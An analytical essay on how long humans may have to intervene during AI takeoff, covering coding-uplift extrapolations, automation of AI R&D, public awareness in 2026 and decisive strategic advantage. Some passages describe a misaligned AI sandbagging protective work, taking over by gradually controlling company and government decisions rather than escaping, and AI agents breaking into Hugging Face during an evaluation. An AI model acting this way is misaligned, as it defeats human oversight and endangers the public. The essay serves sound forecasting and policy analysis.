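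Cotra thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that the companies don't redirect much AI labour to safety. They haven't said how much they would redirect, and each would be under great pressure to stay ahead of its competitors. A company whose AIs could do the work of 100,000 very smart people might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety. Large organisations are also bad at sudden changes, so Cotra would like the share of AI labour that goes to safety to rise steadily as the AIs improve, rather than in one huge jump at the end. That increase would have to start before crunch time, and so would stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, which takes a long time however good the AI is.

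An earlier start has limits too. AI might become excellent at AI R&D while remaining poor at policy, negotiation or even safety research, and it would then be little help with those tasks in the early months. Cotra expects AI labour to become more useful during crunch time, when AIs that are good at AI research could help fill the gaps in their own skills. A misaligned AI would also have a reason to do any protective work badly, whether that was alignment research or pandemic preparation.

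She also assumes in her 12-month figure that nobody slows AI progress. If a clear warning came, she would favor spreading the transition over 10 or 20 years. She would rather have AI improve slowly throughout than have a long pause followed by a jump.

80,000 Hours had recorded the interview the previous October, and it was already becoming outdated when it came out. About two weeks after its release, on 5 March, Cotra published a post called "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)". According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, the predictions she had made in January were already starting to come true.

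### How much an earlier start adds

The August 2026 update to the AI Futures Model came with an extrapolation of coding uplift that is simple enough to do by hand. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so uplift minus one measures what AI adds. The extrapolation assumes this amount doubles at regular intervals until it is large enough for AC.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a coding uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

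number of doublings = log₂(19) ≈ 4.25

time from 2x uplift to AC = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Opening the window at 2x coding uplift instead of at AC thus lengthens it by about 21 months. Lifland's two years from AC to ASI, for example, would become roughly three years and nine months.

The doubling time is probably the least certain of the three inputs. The main evidence comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift. Their answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But part of that rise came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

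With a doubling time of 3.5 months, opening the window 4.25 doublings earlier adds only about 15 months. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but that wouldn't distort the doubling time much unless their overestimates have grown. The exact uplift at AC matters less than the doubling time. In the full model, AC occurs at an uplift of 32, which lengthens the 21 months by less than four.

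The window runs from an uplift of 2 to an uplift of 20, so today's uplift affects how much of the window is left but not how long it is. If the doubling time is five months and the employees were right about 4x, the window opened about eight months before their survey, leaving 13 months until AC. If uplift was only 1.2, the window would open about a year after the survey. At 1.04, the lowest figure Kokotajlo considered, it would open almost two years after the survey.

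AI also does much less work early in the window than late in it. If AI's contribution doubles every five months, just over half of the extra coding it does in those 21 months falls in the last five. If its help with safety research grew at the same rate, most of that help would come shortly before AC. The earlier months would be more useful for work that people have to do themselves, such as writing laws, training inspectors and deciding how much AI labour a company will give to safety.

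### Has the window already opened?

Estimates of uplift in 2026 vary widely, partly because they measure different things. METR found that AI made software developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4x in the spring, but people aren't very good at judging their own uplift. In a 2025 METR experiment, which Kwa cites, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

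Kwa tries to get around self-reports by starting from something Anthropic can count. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, the increase in a researcher's total output is then:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

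The uplift stays close to 2.8 regardless of how well coding can substitute for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers must have moved most of their time to other tasks, and AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times the code. If it substitutes well, they must now spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup would be enough.

The result depends more on whether the new code is as good as the old. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, and speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write code they would not have written by hand, some of which may be barely useful. Kwa settles on about 2.5, but notes that others at METR disagree.

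Counting the share of the work that AI does gives another set of answers. The Decoder reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's products by the second quarter. But *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September that, by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led only 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

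METR, by contrast, had assumed in its simpler timelines model that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI R&D tasks as early as January. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because an AI can do many of the tasks in a project without leading it. But a window that opens at 20% would have opened by January on METR's measure and between February and August on the other.

METR's model also offers a rough way to convert shares into uplift. If AI does a share f of the tasks in almost no time, and people do the rest as before, then:

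uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Davidson's starting point of 20% corresponds to an uplift of 1.25, and Anthropic's 26% to about 1.35. For an uplift of 4, AI would have to do 75% of the tasks.

| Estimate | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of developers | Coding | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| Greenblatt | All labour in AI R&D | 1.7x |
| Kwa | A researcher's total output at Anthropic | About 2.5x |
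| Anthropic's employees | Their own output | 4x |
| Anthropic | Share of AI R&D that Claude leads | 26% in August, under 1% in February |

Most of these figures put AI past Davidson's starting point, so a window that opens at 20% automation of AI R&D has very probably opened, at least at Anthropic. A window that opens at 2x coding uplift has probably opened too, because Greenblatt's 1.7x covers all research labour and his figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. Crunch time in Cotra's sense has not begun, since people still lead most of the research.

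If the window opens when AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it is harder to tell whether it has opened yet. Progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so AI speeds up progress less than it speeds up researchers. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the speedup in progress is the labour speedup raised to the power 0.55. A researcher uplift of 2.5 to 2.8 then makes progress about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, which is close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project calculated in its November update. Both estimates are just under 2, but 2 is well within their error bars.

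### Where to draw the line

A critic could object that all these starting points are arbitrary, because shares and speedups rise gradually and nothing in particular happens when AI reaches 20% of the tasks or an uplift of 2. Someone could choose the threshold to get the window they want, such as 10% for a long one or 80% for a short one. AC at least corresponds to a choice a company could face between its engineers and its AI.

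One reply is that a threshold can be useful without being natural. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour works because drivers know it in advance and the police can measure it, even though nothing special happens to a car at that speed. Similarly, if a company states a threshold and how it will measure progress towards it, other people can track whether the company has reached it.

The large AI companies have set thresholds like this in their safety frameworks. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, AI reaches the "High" level when it helps as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher would. At the "Critical" level, AI either is a superhuman research scientist or makes it possible to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. In Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, AI reaches the lower of two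 levels when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. In both frameworks, the lower level describes partial automation and the higher one is close to SAR.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's goals of having an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. Meeting both goals on time would put 18 months between partial and full automation, close to the 15 to 21 months that the uplift extrapolation gives for a similar stretch. The September date has passed, but "intern" is so vague that outsiders have no agreed way to tell whether OpenAI met its goal.

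Anthropic's threshold is easier to test, and people have already argued over whether the company has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating R&D because it couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. Most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. By April the company was using a different standard, which was whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of its overall pace of AI progress.

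In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

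This partly supports the reply to the critic. METR could check the claim because Anthropic had named a number. But researchers disagree about how much faster people would have to work for overall progress to double. Greenblatt's formula gives about 3.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests about 5. Anthropic said the uplift would have to be roughly ten times what it had observed, which means about 40 if the 4x from the employee survey is the right baseline. A company that believes 40 will think it has far more time before the threshold than one that believes 3.5.

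The threshold also leaves out growth in computing power, because it includes only the acceleration from AI. In Kwa's example, a company has eight times as much computing power after two years, and AI makes its researchers 3.5 times as productive. Its progress would be about five times as fast as before, even though it had only just reached the threshold.

Cotra has proposed a less arbitrary milestone, which she calls parity. AI research reaches parity when a company would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by firing all its human researchers. People might still be better at some parts of the work, but AI as a whole would contribute more than they do. Redwood Research's Greenblatt puts the chance of parity by the end of 2028 at about 30%, and his median estimate for the time from parity to TED-AI is about 1.75 years. No company will fire all its researchers to find out whether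 it has reached parity, so it would have to infer this from the same shares and speedups.

Outsiders are in a worse position. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says public evidence on automated AI R&D comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Cotra wants companies to report on a fixed schedule, even when they haven't released a new model. She particularly wants to know what share of code changes AI has both written and reviewed, because that would show how much of the work people no longer check.

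## Opening the window when governments and the public notice

A company could pass every milestone described so far without telling anyone outside. If it did, only its staff could use a window that opened at automated coding or when AI doubled the pace of research. A parliament, for example, would not debate a pause because of a system it didn't know about. The alternative is to start the window when governments and the public learn that there is something to act on.

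### Who has to notice

People inside the company notice first and can do the most in response. They can stop a training run, hold back a model, or resign and tell the press why. Starting the window when they notice gives almost the same date as starting it when the capability appears, although even insiders can be unsure how much AI is speeding up their research.

Governments will probably find out next. Lifland told AXRP that the companies in *AI 2027* involve the government on purpose, because they want a good relationship with it and don't want officials to discover later that they were hiding very capable AIs. But different parts of a government can notice or react at different times. In the story, the President knows about the new system five months before Congress reacts.

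The public is usually the last to notice. It can't switch anything off itself, so it has to work through elections, lawsuits and pressure on officials, which take time. If the window closes in December 2027, as it does in that scenario, it lasts nine months for the company, seven for the President and about two for newspaper readers.

### Why outsiders find out late

AI companies use new models themselves before they sell them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment, meaning that a system is available only within the company that developed it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. That delay mattered little for takeoff, because GPT-4 couldn't do much AI research. If the model were a superhuman coder, the same delay would take up almost half of a 13-month window.

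Apollo expects AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and it describes incentives to keep them secret. Announcing a breakthrough shows rivals what is possible, and releasing the model lets them study it. If the AI is good at AI research, the company may also gain more from using it than from selling it.

Safety testing doesn't necessarily shorten the delay, because companies have tended to tie it to release. METR objected to this in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A model can do harm before release if somebody steals it or if it helps to build its successor. This makes it different from products such as cars and toys, where testing before release is standard and the main danger is to the customer.

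California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Act exempts them from the state's public records law, so California officials could learn of a dangerous system before the public does, and perhaps before the federal government does.

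Competition may do more than the law to narrow the gap between companies' internal AI and what the public can see. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's internal AI is often at least a few months ahead of anything public. Lifland told AXRP that a closer race would probably shrink this gap. A company with a comfortable lead can delay releasing its best model, but if its rivals are only a month behind, they will soon be selling something as good. The scenario put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that the real top American companies were within about two months of each other.

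A commenter on their post guessed that customers were getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies that made them, but admitted to speculating. Even if that is right, it applies to models that companies want to sell, and applies less to a system that a company would rather keep for its own research. People can also use a new model every day without learning how much it speeds up the work of the company that made it.

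In a close race, people might find out sooner what the AIs can do, but each company would be less willing to stop. Lifland pointed out that the companies don't trust each other, so they would be racing one another as well as China.

### Subtracting the delay

If the closing milestone stays the same, moving the start of the window from the capability to the moment people notice it only requires a subtraction:

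window from awareness = window from capability milestone − delay before people notice

The April 2025 takeoff forecast gives a median window of 13 months from SC to ASI. We can use three possible delays to illustrate how much of that window would be left when governments and the public notice.

| Delay before people notice | Window from awareness |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months |
| 7 months | 6 months |
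| 14 months | None: people notice a month after the window has closed |

A government would learn within about three months if companies sent it frank quarterly reports and somebody read them promptly. In *AI 2027*, the press leak comes seven months after SC. A 14-month delay would require a company to keep its secret that long, which is hard to imagine in a close race but easier if the government helps.

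The table uses a median, but the forecast's range is very wide. Its 80% interval for the window starts at three months, so in roughly a tenth of the simulations even the shortest of these delays leaves no time. A 14-month delay leaves no time in slightly more than half of them. In many of the others, the delay makes little difference because takeoff lasts for years or decades. With Lifland's later estimate of two years from AC to ASI, a 14-month delay would leave ten months.

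Treating the delay as a fixed number is also a simplification, because it probably depends on the speed of takeoff. It isn't obvious whether a faster takeoff would shorten or lengthen the delay. A slow takeoff gives employees more months to leak information, but a fast one produces changes that are harder to hide.

The delay can also be negative. If people become alarmed six months before the SC exists, the formula gives a window of 13 + 6 = 19 months. Such early alarm became much more realistic in 2026.

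### What people noticed in 2026

*AI 2027* predicted how much the public would care about AI as well as AI's capabilities. In August 2026, AI Futures Project called its prediction about public salience its biggest error, because the survey it had chosen to track showed no progress. It also wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey, since AI seemed to its forecasters much more salient than a year earlier. The scenario also had China's leadership consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026. The group thought it would have heard if that had happened, and concluded that China had not yet woken up to AI as the scenario described.

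The choice of survey question can make a large difference. One common question asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, but a person can be very worried about AI and still name something else. Forecasters discussing Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* noted that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5%, while inflation reached only 9%. They still expected the figure for AI or technology to reach 11.7% by January 2028.

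Ranking many issues gives a more sensitive measure of public attention. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance to Americans but had risen more than any other over the past year. A survey that recorded only the biggest problems could have missed this rise.

Several events then drew attention to it. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that METR later investigated. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups held the following month. The plan was to start with people's everyday worries about AI and move on to catastrophic risks, but it unexpectedly took a real example of harm to make those risks plausible. Adding the story of the break-in made a real difference, although it also reminded participants of *Terminator* and *2001: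 A Space Odyssey*. Focus groups are small, and these participants heard the story from a moderator, so the result doesn't show how many Americans had noticed the break-in themselves.

Jacob Coxon's resignation reached far more people. Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and said in a post on 8 September that neither company was acting responsibly. The post had over 110 million views when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) came out the next day. Axios wrote that the risk of extinction had turned from an esoteric debate into a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and the public.

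Little in the warning was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why it had spread when so many similar warnings hadn't. If people could have noticed a year earlier, from much the same warning, then the window's opening date depends partly on which post happens to go viral, which makes it hard to forecast.

Polls from the following weeks found widespread concern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Thirty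 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

It is harder to tell how much of this concern was new. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), worry was growing fast in mid-September, and 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. But Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since March, at 53%, even after the break-in and the resignation that summer. That question is about daily life, so people may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

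Politicians reacted within days. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* described a bill to pause advanced development until safety rules were in place, and reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had promised to introduce his own. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic to postpone its stock market listing while someone investigated Coxon's claims.

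On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. A connection with the resignation is plausible given the timing, but the timing doesn't prove one.

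By the midterm elections on 3 November, AI still ranked far below most voters' main concerns. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026). Living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an earlier survey described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

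By the end of 2026, therefore, the public had noticed AI if the test is whether people were worried about it, but not if the test is whether they cared about it more than about grocery prices.

### What exactly they noticed

Worrying about AI in general is different from knowing that a particular company has automated its research. Someone could tell Quinnipiac in September that AI might threaten human survival without knowing what any company was running internally. The formula's delay is the time it takes to learn about the automation itself. General alarm can shorten that delay, because worried journalists and legislators ask more questions and employees who want to leak have a readier audience. But if the public became alarmed six months early and learned of the SC seven months late, it would be a mistake to count its window from the alarm and give it 19 months.

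Much of the attention also went to other dangers, and the people surveyed may not have had takeoff in mind. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of American workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covered a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared AI's effects on politics or the economy more than climate change.

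People who are unaware of AI takeoff could still affect it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their communities. If that opposition kept companies from getting the computing power they wanted, it would slow AI research, whatever the voters' reasons. This weakens the claim that no window for intervention exists until people are aware of takeoff. But such opposition is a poor substitute for intervening on purpose. Voters worried about electricity bills have no reason to act when a pause would do the most good, and a company might get around them by building somewhere else.

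### Noticing and acting

This opening milestone is hard to date because awareness grows gradually. One person might date the public's awareness to July 2026 and another to September, while someone who requires half the country to be very concerned would say it hasn't happened yet. Thresholds for AI's share of research have the same problem, but companies can measure that share continuously, whereas polls are irregular and their wording varies. An event such as a briefing to the President or the publication of an incident report is easier to date, but its date shows only when people received the information, not whether they understood it.

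Awareness can also fade, while capabilities normally last. A frightened public may lose interest after a few quiet months, but a company whose AI can do all its coding keeps that ability. The election polls are weak evidence that awareness faded in 2026, because they asked voters to pick the most important issue, and AI had ranked low on that kind of question before September too. Pollsters would need to repeat the September questions to show that concern had faded. If it does fade, a window that starts with awareness might have to open more than once.

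The best-supported objection is that people may notice and then do nothing. Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, complained that Coxon's post, which by then had over 150 million views, left the public anxious and with no idea what to do next. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) had already argued that talking to people directly about existential risk wouldn't build the movement needed to demand action. Another obstacle is that people who want somebody to intervene may see nobody they would trust to do it. In the September polls, Labow found that 39% of Americans trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

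Even a quick response takes up part of the window. The White House accord came three weeks after Coxon's post, but the companies' deadline for hiring auditors came almost four months after the post. If the public learned of an SC after seven months and a comparable response took another four, only two of the 13 months would remain. The accord is voluntary, and a law would probably take longer, particularly if people noticed shortly before an election and had to wait for a new Congress.

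Defenders of the awareness milestone can accept all of this, because they need only claim that noticing is necessary, though far from sufficient, for a deliberate public response. They seem right about that, since a legislature that learns of a takeoff in the eighth month can't use the first seven. A figure of 13 months would badly mislead legislators about how long they had, though not the company's own researchers, who know from the start and could stop the work in the first week.

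Unlike the capability milestones, the date when governments and the public notice can change without any change in the technology. Cutting the delay before they notice from seven months to three gives the public four more months to intervene, the same gain as lengthening the whole takeoff by four months. A reporting rule could achieve that, but only if it were in force before the company had anything to hide.

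## Closing the window at decisive strategic advantage

A government that learns about a dangerous system early may still be unable to act if whoever controls the system is already strong enough to ignore the government. Some writers therefore close the window when one actor, whether a state, a company or an AI, becomes able to overpower everyone else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

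### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom's definition of decisive strategic advantage requires only the ability to dominate. Daniel Kokotajlo stressed this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, noting that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. For example, a company with a well-aligned AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects instead of taking over.

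The window closes when someone gains a decisive strategic advantage, because from then on everyone else depends on what the holder chooses to do. Ending the window only when the holder uses that advantage would repeat the problem with the three-year window in *AI 2027*, most of which comes after people have lost their chance to intervene.

Rivals may also act before anyone has the advantage. States have started preventive wars because they feared a rival was about to become dominant, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Such a war would be less likely if policymakers dismissed the danger from AI as science fiction, as they may, but they might risk nuclear war if they could see that the other side's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use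 such an advantage against them. The reassurance would only have to last until the strategic situation changed.

### Before or after superintelligence

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* treats superintelligence and decisive advantage as almost simultaneous. If AI improves itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI soon has superintelligence, and with it a decisive advantage unless others quickly constrain it. A window that closes at decisive advantage would then be about as long as one that closes at superintelligence.

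Decisive strategic advantage could come later if intelligence alone isn't enough to secure it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that the leader might need a lead big enough to undermine its adversaries' nuclear deterrence, perhaps with new kinds of weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, whom *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites, argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even ASI would struggle to overcome them.

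This point could also come earlier. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro had each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and many local allies had also helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI could have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

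An AI might not need to fight a war. Lifland said on AXRP that a misaligned AI would probably do better to stay inside its company than to escape. If it escaped, it would have far fewer chips and people might unite against it. By staying, it could make more and more of the company's decisions, and later the government's, because it was so useful. An AI that gained control of a powerful state this way would not need to build its own army.

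Paul Christiano was more sceptical in the reading group. He thought others were much more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start seizing theirs. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its capabilities changed rapidly and took the world by surprise.

### How a lead of months can become decisive

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that someone could gain a decisive advantage even in a gradual takeoff. People who expect a gradual takeoff often doubt this, since many companies and countries would be improving at once. Kokotajlo accepted that premise, and started from Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

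He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be. He put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

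A simple case shows how this works. Two companies improve at the same accelerating pace, one of them six months behind, and neither learns from the other. The follower reaches every level exactly six months after the leader, so the gap between them is whatever the leader has achieved in the last six months:

gap in years of ordinary progress = lead in years × leader's average pace during that time

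| Leader's pace (Industrial Revolution = 1) | Gap with a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months |
| 10 | 5 years |
| 60 | 30 years |
| 100 | 50 years |

Kokotajlo compares a lead in AI progress to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The car that starts three seconds behind stays three seconds behind, but the distance between them grows. His original post equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years, but the speedup he assumes, 10 to 100 times, gives only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead therefore meets his 30-year standard for being decisive only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

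Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in his argument. A lead stays the same in months only if the leader makes its own progress. Suppose both companies get most of their ideas from public research, and the leader's secrets are worth half a year of ordinary progress. When everyone's pace rises tenfold, the follower can close the gap in about 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need secrets worth five years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo concluded that his argument had been wrong, and that decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is shared. But he still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead for decisive advantage.

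If AI does the research inside a company that keeps the results to itself, the situation is closer to the two cars. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought no top American company had a lead of more than about two months. But at a SAR's uplift of 25, even a two-month lead would equal about four years of software research at the human pace. At a SIAR's uplift of 250, it would equal about 42 years. The leader would still have to turn this progress in AI software into power over its rivals.

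Theft could shrink the gap between the leader and its rivals. Kokotajlo expected spies and leakers to work only slightly faster than they do now, however fast AI research became. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* similarly argues that technology in general spreads at a human pace. But a thief who copies the AI model gets years of progress at once. *Against racing to AGI* therefore considers a huge lead unlikely if the leader can't prevent such thefts and its rivals are skilled enough to use and improve what they steal.

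### Factories, robots and weapons

In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suggests a way to measure takeoff that accounts for the physical world. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress at the old human pace these fields would make in each calendar year.

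People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would improve itself for some months while physical technology changed little, then take only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. In a slow takeoff, AI can't improve itself so quickly until it has also automated the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs. The world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects most sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly. She thinks a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it became a lead of centuries in weapons technology.

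The leader would still have to make the weapons. An industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, would let it do so on a huge scale. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast this could happen, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today, extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them. If robots could do the work, the economy could reinvest much more of its output, and Binder calculates that it would double roughly every year. A country with a two-year head start would then produce about four times as much as its rival.

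Reaching that pace takes time because today's economy has few robots and few machines that make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

How much industry is enough for a decisive advantage is uncertain. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson sets the threshold at more than half of world output. Above it, a country could eventually leave all the others behind without attacking anyone, provided that larger economies grow faster. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so it would have to triple its own to match the other three quarters, if they stood still:

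number of doublings = log₂(3) ≈ 1.6

If total output grew at the pace Binder gives for electricity, this would take about 5.2 years. His estimate starts when AI can do people's cognitive work, which is roughly TED-AI. Lifland's median for reaching TED-AI is 1.25 years after AC.

| Closing milestone | Window from AC |
|---|---|
| ASI | 2 years |
| ASI plus two years of industrial growth, as in *AI 2027* | About 4 years |
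| The leading country outproduces the rest of the world | About 6.4 years |

Closing the window at physical dominance could therefore add two to more than four years. These sums are rough, partly because adding medians doesn't give the median of the total. The last figure would be higher if other countries grew too. It could be much lower if superintelligence invented better ways of making things, a possibility Binder leaves out.

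Military dominance might also take much less than half of world output. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why a country with an economy twice the size of a rival's could have a 30-year technological lead, enough to dominate the rival militarily. They also consider whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. In that case, the first country to build ASI would not end up dominant.

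Davidson mainly doubts that the leader could keep its technology to itself. American AIs could earn a lot by directing German workers in German factories, but the robots made there would then be in Germany. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A more likely route is for the United States and its allies, who already produce more than half of world output, to shut authoritarian countries out.

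### Several leaders at once

When several companies are nearly equal, none may gain a decisive advantage, and each can keep the others in check. Lifland thinks this would make a dangerous concentration of power somewhat less likely. But he told AXRP that winner-take-all effects might grow stronger as AI became very capable, even among companies that had been close until then. The company with the best AI would get more value from each chip, so it could afford to buy its rivals' chips. It could also use its AI to lobby for rules that protected its lead.

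The government's choice could matter more than small differences in capability. Lifland said that if officials mostly used one company's AIs and did what its chief executive wanted, that company could probably crush its competitors. He was unsure how strong these effects would be.

Lifland also described a possible "lock-in moment", especially in a fast takeoff, when one actor or a few gain control over what happens next. They might be the American government, the American and Chinese governments together, or a government and a company. Many AIs could exist afterwards, but the future would depend on what those actors had chosen.

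Bostrom's definition of decisive strategic advantage refers to a single actor. If two governments jointly controlled the future but neither could defeat the other, nobody would have a decisive advantage by his definition, though everyone else would have lost their say. Kokotajlo's definition is broader and allows a successful coalition to count as one project, so the window would close in this case too. A world of evenly matched rivals might never reach the milestone, even if people lost control of all their AIs.

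### A window that closes for some people first

A decisive advantage takes power away from everyone except the actor that holds it. If that actor is a company that still controls its AI, its managers can pause, retrain the system or share the technology. Rivals and foreign governments can only try to persuade them. The same date can therefore end the window for most of the world but matter fairly little to the leader. If the AI itself has the advantage, the window closes for the company as well.

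Citizens may lose their influence even in the leading country. Governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder argues that this has helped keep rulers accountable. A state with automated factories and weapons would need its citizens much less.

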